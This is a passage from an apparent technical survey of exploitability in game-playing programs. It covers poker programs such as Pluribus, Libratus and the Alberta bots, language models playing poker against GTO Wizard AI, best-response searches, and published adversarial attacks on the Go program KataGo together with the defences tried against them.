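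*AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Brown as recalling that he gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held at the end of each day. In an ordinary match, players never see the cards an opponent folds. Twenty days of play against four experts who shared notes and saw the hidden cards afterward was a harder test than most matches, but like any match, it did not establish an upper limit on the program's exploitability. (The same work wrongly calls Libratus a neural-network program; its strategy consisted of tables.)

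The theorem behind safe subgame solving guarantees that the refined strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. But nobody could compute the blueprint's exploitability in a game of this size, so the theorem doesn't give an upper limit on the refined strategy's exploitability either.

### Pluribus

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, compared with millions of core-hours for Libratus. Like DeepStack, it searches a limited number of moves ahead during play, but it evaluates the positions where the search stops differently. It assumes that each player still in the hand can continue with the blueprint or with one of three altered versions, one that makes folding more likely, one calling and one raising.

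A program can choose a bad strategy if its search assumes a fixed continuation. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program chooses first, in secret, and its search assumes that the opponent will then choose evenly at random. Rock, paper and scissors all have the same expected score, so the program has no reason to avoid always choosing rock. If the search lets the opponent switch to a continuation that favours paper, it correctly rates always choosing rock as a losing strategy.

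Pluribus played professionals in two formats, and its designers used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck in both.

| Format | Human players | Hands | Pluribus's result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one program | drawn from 13 professionals who had each won over $1 million | 10,000 | 48, standard error 25 |
| One human, five copies of the program | Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias | 5,000 each | 32, standard error 15 |

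The copies of Pluribus had no information about who sat where and couldn't collude. Both results are significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test, though the first only narrowly. In the five-human format, Pluribus faced opponents with different styles. In the other format, a single professional could look for a flaw shared by all five copies of Pluribus, but neither of the two who tried found one in 5,000 hands.

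Brown and Sandholm stated that equilibrium guarantees do not carry over to six players, and that they aimed to build a program that beats strong humans in practice. Besides the loss of the minimax guarantee, they pointed to the problem of coordinating on one equilibrium. In the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium separately and takes their own place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

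Safe subgame solving doesn't carry over to multiplayer games either. Li and Huang (2026) observe in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* that Pluribus's re-solving is a heuristic with no safety guarantee.

### Safety with more than two players

The two-player proof relies on the program losing whatever the opponent gains in the subgame. With three players, value can also move between the opponents. In one of Li and Huang's examples, the program switches to an action that takes 1 from opponent J and gives 1 to opponent K. J could now gain 1 by choosing differently, so the new set of strategies is further from equilibrium. But the most J can get is still no higher than its value under the blueprint, so checking J's values alone doesn't reveal the problem. It can be detected by checking K, who now earns more than under the blueprint.

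Li and Huang prove a bound that takes this into account. They measure a set of strategies by its best-response gap, the most that any one player could gain by deviating. After the program revises its play in a subgame,

$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; \text{old gap} + A + \varepsilon + \sum_q M_q + \Theta .$$

Here $A$ is what the program could have gained in the subgame against opponents who follow the blueprint, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of this gain that the revision misses. $A$ belongs in the bound because a program that starts playing a subgame better can make entering it a mistake for an opponent. $M_q$ is how much more opponent $q$ can earn in the subgame than its expected payoff under the blueprint, and $\Theta$ limits how much the players' total payoff can change. In poker, $\Theta$ is zero unless the house takes a cut of the pot.

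The program can calculate the bound after each re-solve and keep the blueprint if the bound is too high. Without this check, re-solving raised the gap beyond a small tolerance 80% of the time in three-player Kuhn poker and 12% of the time in three-player Leduc. The check rejected every harmful revision, but it was conservative. It accepted 86% of revisions from the standard re-solving method in Leduc and only 41% in Kuhn. With six players, the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the re-solve.

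The check also gives a weaker guarantee than safe subgame solving gives with two players. A small gap means that no player can gain much by deviating alone, but it doesn't guarantee the program any minimum winnings.

Finding a good multiplayer equilibrium is still hard. Ganzfried notes that the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. In three-player Kuhn poker, an exact solver took 1.1 seconds on the four-card version but failed to solve the five-card version in eight hours, although each player has only 20 information sets in that version.

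Ganzfried's approximate method, which overtook CFR on the five-card game, is also sensitive to which quantity it minimizes. It normally minimizes the sum of the players' gains from deviating. When it minimized the largest gain instead, that gain ended at 0.0236, nearly fifteen times higher than when it minimized the sum. Ganzfried attributes the difference to the sum being smoother, so that small steps give better information about which direction to move.

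### GTO Wizard AI and language models

Since the matches of 2015 to 2019, two-player no-limit programs have usually been measured against other programs. GTO Wizard AI, a commercial system, computes its strategy in real time using neural networks trained by self-play. Provost and colleagues report that in 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. They put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 bb/100.

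Slumbot plays a precomputed strategy without subgame solving and remains a useful opponent for methods that do the same. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) trained a program that can choose any bet size rather than one from a fixed list. After 900,000 hands, it was ahead of Slumbot by 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g, which is indistinguishable from a draw.

General-purpose language models have always been far weaker than GTO Wizard AI, but they are catching up quickly. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues had fourteen of them play 5,000 hands each without tools. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 bb/100, while GPT-4, which is less than three years older, lost 136 bb/100. Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models and added a set of rules to help them. The table combines both sets of results. All are corrected for luck, except possibly Slumbot's.

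| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with PokerSkill | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| PokerSkill rules, no language model | −13.2 ± 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
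| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Always folding | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |

PokerSkill is ordinary code that reads the state of the hand, classifies the cards and the betting so far, and gives the language model relevant advice and a short list of reasonable actions. It also sets a limit on how much betting each hand justifies, so that the model doesn't call three large bets in a row with a middling pair. The code doesn't use a solver during play, but the experienced players who wrote the advice had studied solvers for years.

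GPT-5.5 improved by 7.5 bb/100, a little over twice the standard error. Claude Opus 4.7's improvement was barely larger than its standard error, so it could be chance. The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the combination beat both, which suggests that the model's judgement improves play when several actions are reasonable.

Some of the models' losses come from misreading the cards. Provost and colleagues found that even GPT-5.3 mistook suited hands for unsuited ones, or the reverse, about 2% of the time. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* that older and smaller models sometimes reasoned correctly that a hand was weak and then raised with it. In Leduc, all eight models they tested lost to CFR⁺, though each match lasted only 100 hands. Training the models on expert reasoning improved their explanations more than their play,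 so Dai and colleagues taught them to use a solver instead.

The models also mix their actions too little. When GPT-5.3 reraises before the first public cards are dealt, it almost always has one of the very best hands, so an observant opponent can fold all but the very best hands. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to this, so a model's exploitability could be much higher than its losses in the table.

Language models rank differently when they play each other than when they play GTO Wizard AI. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands against each other in sessions of 100, showing both players' cards after every hand so that the models could adapt. GPT-5.2 came first with +46.6 bb/100. Grok 4 came third with +27.1, although it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, because it won so heavily from weak opponents such as GPT-5 mini.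 Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2. Against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 had done about as badly as a player who always folds, and Gemini 3 Pro had lost half as much. The two tests used different stack sizes and instructions, which may explain part of the reversal. Another possible reason is that an aggressive style can win large pots from opponents who defend badly but lose heavily to one who defends well.

*Poker Arena* (2026) likewise found no overall leader among seven models in 50 tournaments. Letting models keep notes between games helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. With only 1,000 hands in total, though, luck could account for much of this. All of these experiments used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and if models have kept improving at the rate shown in the table, current ones probably lose less.

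## Exploitability when the opponent's abilities are limited

Nobody can compute a best response to a full-size no-limit hold'em program, so researchers test such programs against the strongest opponent that some restricted method can find. The result depends on the restriction. Let $C$ be a class of strategies for the first player, such as all those that use only a few bet sizes, or all those that a certain amount of computing can produce. The second player's exploitability relative to $C$ is

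$$\varepsilon_C(\sigma_2) \;=\; \max_{\sigma_1' \in C} u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) \;-\; v .$$

The only change from the ordinary definition is that the maximum covers $C$ instead of every strategy. If a larger class $D$ contains everything in $C$, the maximum over $D$ can't be smaller, so

$$\varepsilon_C(\sigma_2) \;\le\; \varepsilon_D(\sigma_2) \;\le\; \varepsilon(\sigma_2).$$

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker never bluffs. Exploiting this player fully requires folding Q to every bet, but suppose the first player is too suspicious to do that and calls with Q with probability at least $c$. The first player then does best by calling with probability exactly $c$ and otherwise playing the best response, so the second player's exploitability relative to this class of opponents is $1/9 - c/6$.

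| How often the first player must call with Q | Exploitability relative to the class (antes per hand) |
|---|---|
| always | −1/18 |
| at least two times in three | 0 |
| at least half the time | 1/36 |
| no restriction | 1/9 |

The negative figure means even the best player in the class earns less than the game value. Full exploitability can't be negative, because the full class includes equilibrium play.

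A search may also miss the best opposing strategy in its class. Its result is still a lower bound on exploitability, but a program that beats the strategy it finds may lose badly to another in the same class.

### Local best response

*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), a search of this kind that takes little compute. LBR plays ordinary hands against a program without seeing its cards, but it can look up the probability of every action the program might take with any hand.

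LBR uses these probabilities to track the program's range exactly. At the start of a hand, it treats every private hand that doesn't contain any of LBR's own cards as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

To choose an action, LBR assumes that there will be no more betting after its move. Let $P$ be the pot, $k$ the amount needed to call, and $p$ LBR's chance of winning a showdown against the current range. Folding is worth 0 and calling is worth $pP - (1-p)k$. If LBR raises by $b$, the program folds some fraction $f$ of its range, and LBR has a different chance $p'$ of beating the hands that remain. The raise is therefore worth

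$$fP + (1-f)\big[\,p'(P+b) - (1-p')(k+b)\,\big].$$

Suppose the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4. If LBR bets 10, the program folds half its hands, and LBR wins 30% of the time against the other half. The bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5, which is more than checking, so LBR bluffs.

LBR's calculation leaves out later betting, including raises by the opponent and the option of waiting for a better moment to bet. This reduces its winnings even against a player who always calls. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response to that player is to wait until all the cards are out and go all-in with the better half of hands. It wins three-quarters of those bets, for an average of 50 big blinds per hand. LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half, and it won only 34 big blinds per hand. When Lisý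 and Bowling restricted it to checking or calling in the first two rounds, it won 49.

They tested LBR on programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016. They also tested it on Full Cards, a program that distinguishes every hand but considers only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all-in. Moravčík and colleagues later ran similar tests on DeepStack. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g. In the two middle columns, LBR only checked or called until the third betting round.

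| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized bet or all-in, from round 3 | 56 bet sizes, from round 3 | 56 bet sizes, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 | 619 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 574 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 2,429 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,607 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | not tested |

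The four competition programs each lost more than 3,000 mbb/g, over four times what they would lose by folding every hand. Yet in the 2016 matches among the top three programs, every margin was less than 24 mbb/g. The programs shared a method, and matches among them revealed little about their common weaknesses.

Most of Hyperborean 2014's loss came from grouping hands together. LBR still won 4,789 mbb/g when it used only bet sizes that the program had considered in advance, so the program's rounding of unfamiliar bets can't explain that loss.

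More options didn't always help LBR. With 56 bet sizes in every round, it won only 574 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, because it bet too early and made the program fold when the pot would have grown. A larger class of opponents always contains one at least as good, but a greedy search may not find it. The choice of settings can even reverse a ranking. Act1 looks three times as exploitable as Slumbot in the last column, but less exploitable in the other three. Since all these figures are lower bounds, we can't tell from them which program is more exploitable.

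A program can be exploitable even when a search fails to find a way to beat it. LBR lost 536 mbb/g to Full Cards when it used only the bets the program had considered, but an exact best response using the same bets won 90 mbb/g. When LBR used other bet sizes, which Full Cards had to round, it won 2,403 mbb/g.

LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting. It lost 602 mbb/g when it used 56 bet sizes only in the second round. Unfamiliar bet sizes did not help LBR as they had against Full Cards, which suggests that solving for the actual bet removed that weakness. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that exploiting any flaws in DeepStack would take a more sophisticated search.

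### Learned best responses

LBR's assumption that betting will stop makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns the value of each position against a particular opponent. Because that opponent's strategy is fixed, a perfect learner would find a best response.

ISMCTS-BR combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by simulating many continuations. Each simulation starts by drawing the opponent's hidden cards from the exact range, calculated as in LBR. The method then plays forward. It takes the opponent's moves from the opponent's actual strategy, and for its own moves it favours those that look promising or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the position's value. After many games, the method trains the network to predict the final results and to suggest the moves that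 the search selected.

Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR in games where they could compute the exact NashConv. It found between 95% and 99.9% of that value against approximate equilibria for three small versions of the card game Goofspiel and four small versions of the pursuit game Scotland Yard. In limit hold'em, a player who chooses legal actions at random has a NashConv of 8,800 mbb/g, of which ISMCTS-BR found 7,960 and LBR 5,690. LBR did slightly better than ISMCTS-BR against a player who always calls, whose behaviour exactly matches LBR's assumption.

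The learning curve also shows how hard a strategy is to exploit, which the final figure does not. In Leduc, always folding has an exploitability of 1 and a strategy from seven iterations of CFR⁺ has an exploitability of 1.01, but ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to beat the CFR⁺ strategy.

A more general search doesn't always win more. Against a re-creation of Slumbot 2016, ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/g after a large amount of training. LBR won 763 with 56 bet sizes in every round, but 4,020 after its designers used their knowledge of poker and made it wait until the third round. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit programs, also uses LBR alongside an opponent trained by reinforcement learning.

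Timbers and colleagues then tested two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, at Go. The weaker version won only 23% of its games against the stronger one. But the weaker version seemed harder to exploit, since ISMCTS-BR won about 20% of its games against it and 40% against the stronger version.

These two win rates, 20% and 40%, prove very little about the program's exploitability. If players alternate colours and there are no draws, two perfect players each win half their games, so an opponent who wins a fraction $w$ of games shows only that the program's exploitability is at least $w - 1/2$. That lower bound is negative for both win rates.

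ISMCTS-BR's win rate rose to around 90% when it started training against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and moved up in stages to the full 800. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. On either reading, AlphaZero had a serious weakness that the same method failed to find when it trained against the full-strength program from the start.

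### Adversarial policies in Go

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing itself, and it chooses moves using a network and a tree search. The size of the search is measured in visits, the number of positions examined per move. The attackers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network they could query but whose weights they couldn't inspect. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and progressed to later ones that used more search.

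The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Once KataGo had a simple rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the corrected program and found a deeper flaw. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans.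 At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not through greater skill. The adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50.

One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

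Go players had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws. KataGo's games against itself had not exposed them either. Idealized self-play converges to an unexploitable equilibrium, but real training covers only a tiny part of the game, and nothing in it led either copy of KataGo to create the strange positions that the attack needs.

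### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped beating the new versions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program.

One of the other defences had nine rounds of training. In each round, the program trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the program. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The 27% in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

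| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
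| After nine rounds | separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo pointlessly gives up two stones. It then needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it, and a group KataGo had counted as dead survives. The other attacks in the table all use rings, which differ in their size and the stones inside them. Human players find all these ring attacks about equally easy to handle. The defended programs seem to have learned to recognize particular rings instead of the general danger.

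After nine rounds, the program beat every adversary from earlier rounds at almost every setting with a moderate amount of search. It would have seemed safe if tested only against those opponents, but the separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the program's training computation. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe.

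The defences did make attacks harder, especially against programs that search deeply, as the 4% figure shows. The vision transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the cause of the flaw. The remaining candidates are self-play training and deep learning in general, which the experiments don't separate. Both papers suggest trying counterfactual regret minimization or training against a varied population of opponents, but neither tested these in Go.

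*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. A head start of that size shifts the game value in Shin's favour, so even a perfect program could have lost. The match therefore gives no lower bound on KataGo's exploitability in an even game.

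In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb" and making messy moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Losing with that advantage would reveal an enormous mistake by the program. Ke gave no match record, but his description agrees with what Wang and colleagues' Go expert did.

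### When a limited class is the right standard

Full exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to a worst-case opponent, who may never exist. Timbers and colleagues suggest that ordinary match results may matter more when outsiders have little access to a program, because they may be unable to probe it for weaknesses. The claim that Cepheus "essentially" solved limit hold'em also depends on a limited opponent, one who knows the perfect counter-strategy but has only a lifetime to play it.

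Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much computing an attacker needs to train a winning adversary. This distinguishes a program that loses to an obvious trick from one that loses only to an attack requiring more computing than anyone would use. The estimate depends on the best known training method, so a better method could suddenly lower it.

Testing a program only against a limited class of opponents is safe if the limit lasts as long as the program is in use. Human players were always able to carry out the ring attack against the Go program KataGo, but nobody is known to have found it before 2022. Once a computer had found it, people could copy it. A limit on what opponents know can therefore disappear as soon as someone publishes an exploit, while a limit on how many hands a person can play is much more likely to last.

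Restricting access may also protect a program less than it seems. An adversary that Wang and colleagues trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search predicted both programs' moves as if they were KataGo. People who understood the adversary's strategy adapted it much better and have beaten both programs with it.

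Real opponents may not belong to the class a researcher tests against. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested programs for a fighting game by training an opponent with PPO against each one. Most of the programs trained for two-player competition were harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. But human testers beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moments. Passing a test against trained opponents doesn't guarantee safety against people, or vice versa, because neither class contains the other.

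A proof can cover a whole class of opponents, as the proof for logical induction covers all betting strategies that run in polynomial time, but LBR and learned opponents provide evidence only about the strategies they try. A failed search is stronger evidence that a program is hard to exploit when the same method has found weaknesses of known size in similar programs, as ISMCTS-BR did in small games, and when several different searches also fail.

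All these attacks on Go programs also assume that the program stays the same while the attacker studies it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead update itself as attackers try to learn its weaknesses. Their experiments don't test this, and a deceptive opponent could mislead a program that learns from the games it plays.

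## Opponent modelling and equilibrium in the history of computer poker

In the late 1990s, hardly anyone expected a computer to get close to an equilibrium of real poker, so researchers at the University of Alberta built hold'em programs that learned from their opponents in order to win as much as possible from each one. Within about ten years, the same group was building programs that approximated an equilibrium and were meant to be safe against any opponent.

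Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998), in *Opponent Modeling in Poker*, distinguished an "optimal" player, who follows the equilibrium probabilities whoever the opponent is, from a "maximizing" player, who looks for the opponent's mistakes and adjusts to them. They expected the maximizing player to win more, because real players make many mistakes. They also cited Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who had judged in 1997 that nobody was ever likely to solve full-scale poker.

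### Loki and Poki

The 1998 program, Loki, played limit hold'em at tables of up to ten. Its opponent model, an estimate of how a particular opponent plays, gave a weight to every pair of private cards the opponent might hold. For example, Loki might have the ace of diamonds and the queen of clubs when the first three public cards (the flop) are the three of hearts, four of clubs and jack of hearts. The opponent could then hold any of 1,081 pairs, of which 628 are worse than Loki's hand, 9 equal and 444 better. If all were equally likely, Loki would be ahead 58.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

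An opponent's possible hands aren't equally likely, because players tend to fold weak hands and bet strong ones. Loki counted how often each opponent folded, called and raised, separately for each betting round and cost of the action. From these frequencies it estimated how good a hand the opponent needed for each action, and it reduced the weights of hands that fell short. In one example, an opponent who usually needs a fairly good hand to bet does so on a flop containing a jack. Queen-ten of spades was promising before the flop but missed it, so its weight drops from 0.90 to 0.01. Ace-jack of clubs keeps its weight of 1 because it now has a pair of jacks.

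Billings and colleagues put one copy of Loki with this model at a table with nine copies that lacked it. After 100,000 hands, the copy with the model was ahead by about $5,000 in a game with $2 and $4 bets, or 25 mbb/g. This was an easy test, since the nine opponents played alike and never changed. Results against people on the internet were too noisy to show whether the model helped. An earlier version of Loki did well against people at first, until some of them spotted patterns in its play and changed their own.

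*The challenge of poker* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2002) presented Loki's successor, Poki, which also learned statistical models of its opponents. Poki could choose an action by simulation, dealing the opponents likely cards, playing the hand out many times, and comparing the average results of calling and raising. *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (Billings, 2006) explains why this method was unstable. If the model slightly overestimated how often an opponent would fold, raising could look best every time, and the program would raise constantly.

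Poki played better than the average player in low-stakes casino games with a full table, but it was terrible with only two players. Billings, who designed these programs and had played poker professionally, could win more than 800 mbb/g from it, which is more than Poki would have lost by folding every hand.

### PsOpti and the people who probed it

Bluffing matters more in a two-player game, and an unbalanced strategy is easier to punish, so the Alberta group tried equilibrium strategies. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues shrank two-player limit hold'em from about 10¹⁸ states to models of about 10⁷, mainly by sorting each player's hands into six or seven groups per round. They solved these models by linear programming and combined the solutions into a family of programs called PsOpti, for "pseudo-optimal", which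 did no opponent modelling.

PsOpti1 beat every other program tested, but it didn't win the most from weak ones. It won 47 mbb/g against Poki, while Aadapti, a simple program that slowly learned its opponents' habits, won 550. When the two played each other, PsOpti1 won by 251 mbb/g.

Gautam Rao, one of the world's best online players, then played more than 7,000 hands against PsOpti1. Rao usually bet so aggressively that opponents folded, but PsOpti1 would call to the end with nothing better than a queen or a jack. After 3,700 hands Rao was 200 small bets behind (in limit hold'em, a small bet equals the big blind). He stopped to reassess, came back with a less aggressive style, and gained 600 small bets over the next 1,100 hands. He also knew that PsOpti1 did no opponent modelling, so he could test it methodically without worrying that it would adapt. Other players didn't realize this, and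 one complained after losing a 1,000-hand match that "the bot has me figured out now".

Rao finished ahead by 48 mbb/g. A single hand had a standard deviation of about 6 small bets, so the standard error over the match was about 72 mbb/g, too large for the result to show who was better. Billings later analysed the match with a method that filters out much of the luck, and concluded that much of the comeback was due to good cards.

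Billings's own play is better evidence of PsOpti's weaknesses. After studying it for many thousands of hands, he could beat it at more than ten times the rate of any other human. It rarely played a strong hand slowly, so a check or call usually meant it was weak and could be bluffed. It nearly always bet when the opponent checked, so the opponent could check a good hand and then raise. After heavy betting before the flop, it often folded to one small bet, although the pot was at least seven times the amount it needed to call. Billings traced this last flaw to the join between the separately solved models. He thought an expert could learn how to beat the program from a few sentences of advice, much as people later copied the ring attack on KataGo.

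Rao believed that the remedy was a model of the opponent: "Once you add opponent modeling to it, it will kill everyone."

### Vexbot

The group built its next program, Vexbot, around such a model. At each decision, Vexbot searched every way the betting could continue. It estimated how likely the opponent was to make each choice from how often they had made it after the same bets, and its own chance of winning from the hands the opponent had previously shown after those bets.

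For example, suppose the pot holds four small bets in the last round, Vexbot bets two more, and the opponent raises. If Vexbot folds, it loses the four small bets it has put in. If it calls, its total rises to six and the pot to twelve. If 20% of the opponent's past raises here were bluffs, calling with a hand that beats only a bluff averages 0.2 × 12 − 6 = −3.6 small bets, which is better than the −4 from folding, so Vexbot calls. If only 10% were bluffs, calling would average −4.8, so Vexbot would fold. An equilibrium program would play the same way against both opponents.

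Billings reports matches of at least 40,000 hands each between Vexbot, PsOpti4 (a later version of PsOpti), and several weaker programs. The table gives winnings in mbb/g, with a standard error of about 30.

| Opponent | Vexbot | PsOpti4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always raises | 2,983 | 1,354 |
| Always calls | 1,042 | 474 |
| Poki | 601 | 93 |
| Jagbot (fixed rules) | 477 | 59 |
| Hobbybot (adapts slowly) | 349 | 33 |
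| Each other | 52 | −52 |

Vexbot won at least twice as much as PsOpti4 did from every weak program, and more than six times as much from Poki. Its lead over PsOpti4 was less than two standard errors, but a later version beat PsOpti4 by 145 mbb/g.

Vexbot typically needed several thousand hands to find a way to beat PsOpti4, because 6,561 different betting sequences can end with a player showing cards, and most of them rarely occur. To learn faster, it pooled similar sequences, in the crudest case by counting only the total number of raises. It could also get stuck underestimating how often an opponent bluffed, because it would then fold and never see the cards that would have corrected the estimate.

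### Polaris

Polaris, the group's next entrant against professionals, had less to learn because it could choose among several prepared strategies during a match instead of building a model from nothing. In July 2007 it played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in four matches of 500 hands. Each player faced a copy of Polaris at the same time, with the same cards but the seats reversed, so neither side could get better cards overall. Polaris won one match, drew one and lost two. A version that switched between styles played one of the lost matches, and fixed approximations of equilibrium played the other three.

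A year later, an improved Polaris played six professionals in Las Vegas and won three matches, lost two and drew one. Both its component strategies and its method of choosing among them had improved, so the results don't show how much switching between strategies contributed. Over 6,000 hands, Polaris finished 195 big blinds ahead, or about 32 mbb/g. With independent deals, the standard error would have been about 77 mbb/g. Reversing the seats removes some of this noise, but probably not enough to make the win conclusive.

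### Two ways to pick a winner

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which started in 2006, rewarded both opponent modelling and equilibrium play. One rule ranked programs by total winnings against all entrants. The other, in its later form, was an instant runoff that repeatedly removed the program with the worst results and recalculated the standings among the rest. Winning a lot from a weak program helps under the first rule, but under the runoff those winnings no longer count once the weak program is eliminated.

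The 2008 two-player no-limit event shows the difference. The figures are average winnings in small bets per hand, from the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008).

| Program | All four programs | After Ballarat is out | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2-Beta | +1.38 | −0.62 | out |
| BluffBot 3.0 | +1.02 | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| Hyperborean08 | +0.95 | +0.37 | +0.11 |
| Ballarat | −3.36 | out | out |

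Tartanian2-Beta won the most chips because it took 5.37 small bets per hand from Ballarat. It lost to the other two programs in the top three, so the runoff reversed the order of all three.

The limit event also had two winners. GS4-Beta had the highest total winnings, averaging 201 mbb/g, although it lost to four of its eight opponents. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium averaged 181 mbb/g but beat all eight, though two of those wins were too narrow to be certain. Without the two weakest entrants, GS4-Beta would have averaged 33 mbb/g and Hyperborean08-Equilibrium 67. But a win on total chips doesn't prove that a program modelled its opponents, and GS4-Beta's predecessor, GS2, was an approximate-equilibrium program.

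The runoff didn't measure exploitability either. In the 2010 limit event, Rockhopper came first, GGValuta second and Hyperborean-IRO third, according to the Alberta group's news page (CPRG, 2010). Their exploitabilities were 300, 237 and 135 mbb/g respectively, so the least exploitable of the three placed lowest.

### Why equilibrium won

Most matches are too short for a program to learn much about its opponent. Billings thought a program needed to learn within about 100 hands to be useful against people. Over 100 hands of limit hold'em, the standard error of the average result is about 600 mbb/g, twelve times a strong professional's edge, so a program's winnings don't show whether its model of the opponent is helping. Competition rules made learning harder still. Littman and Zinkevich explain in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that the organizers reset every program after 1,000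 hands. Vexbot would have had to start again before it had worked out how to beat PsOpti4. The 2006 entrants used very little learning.

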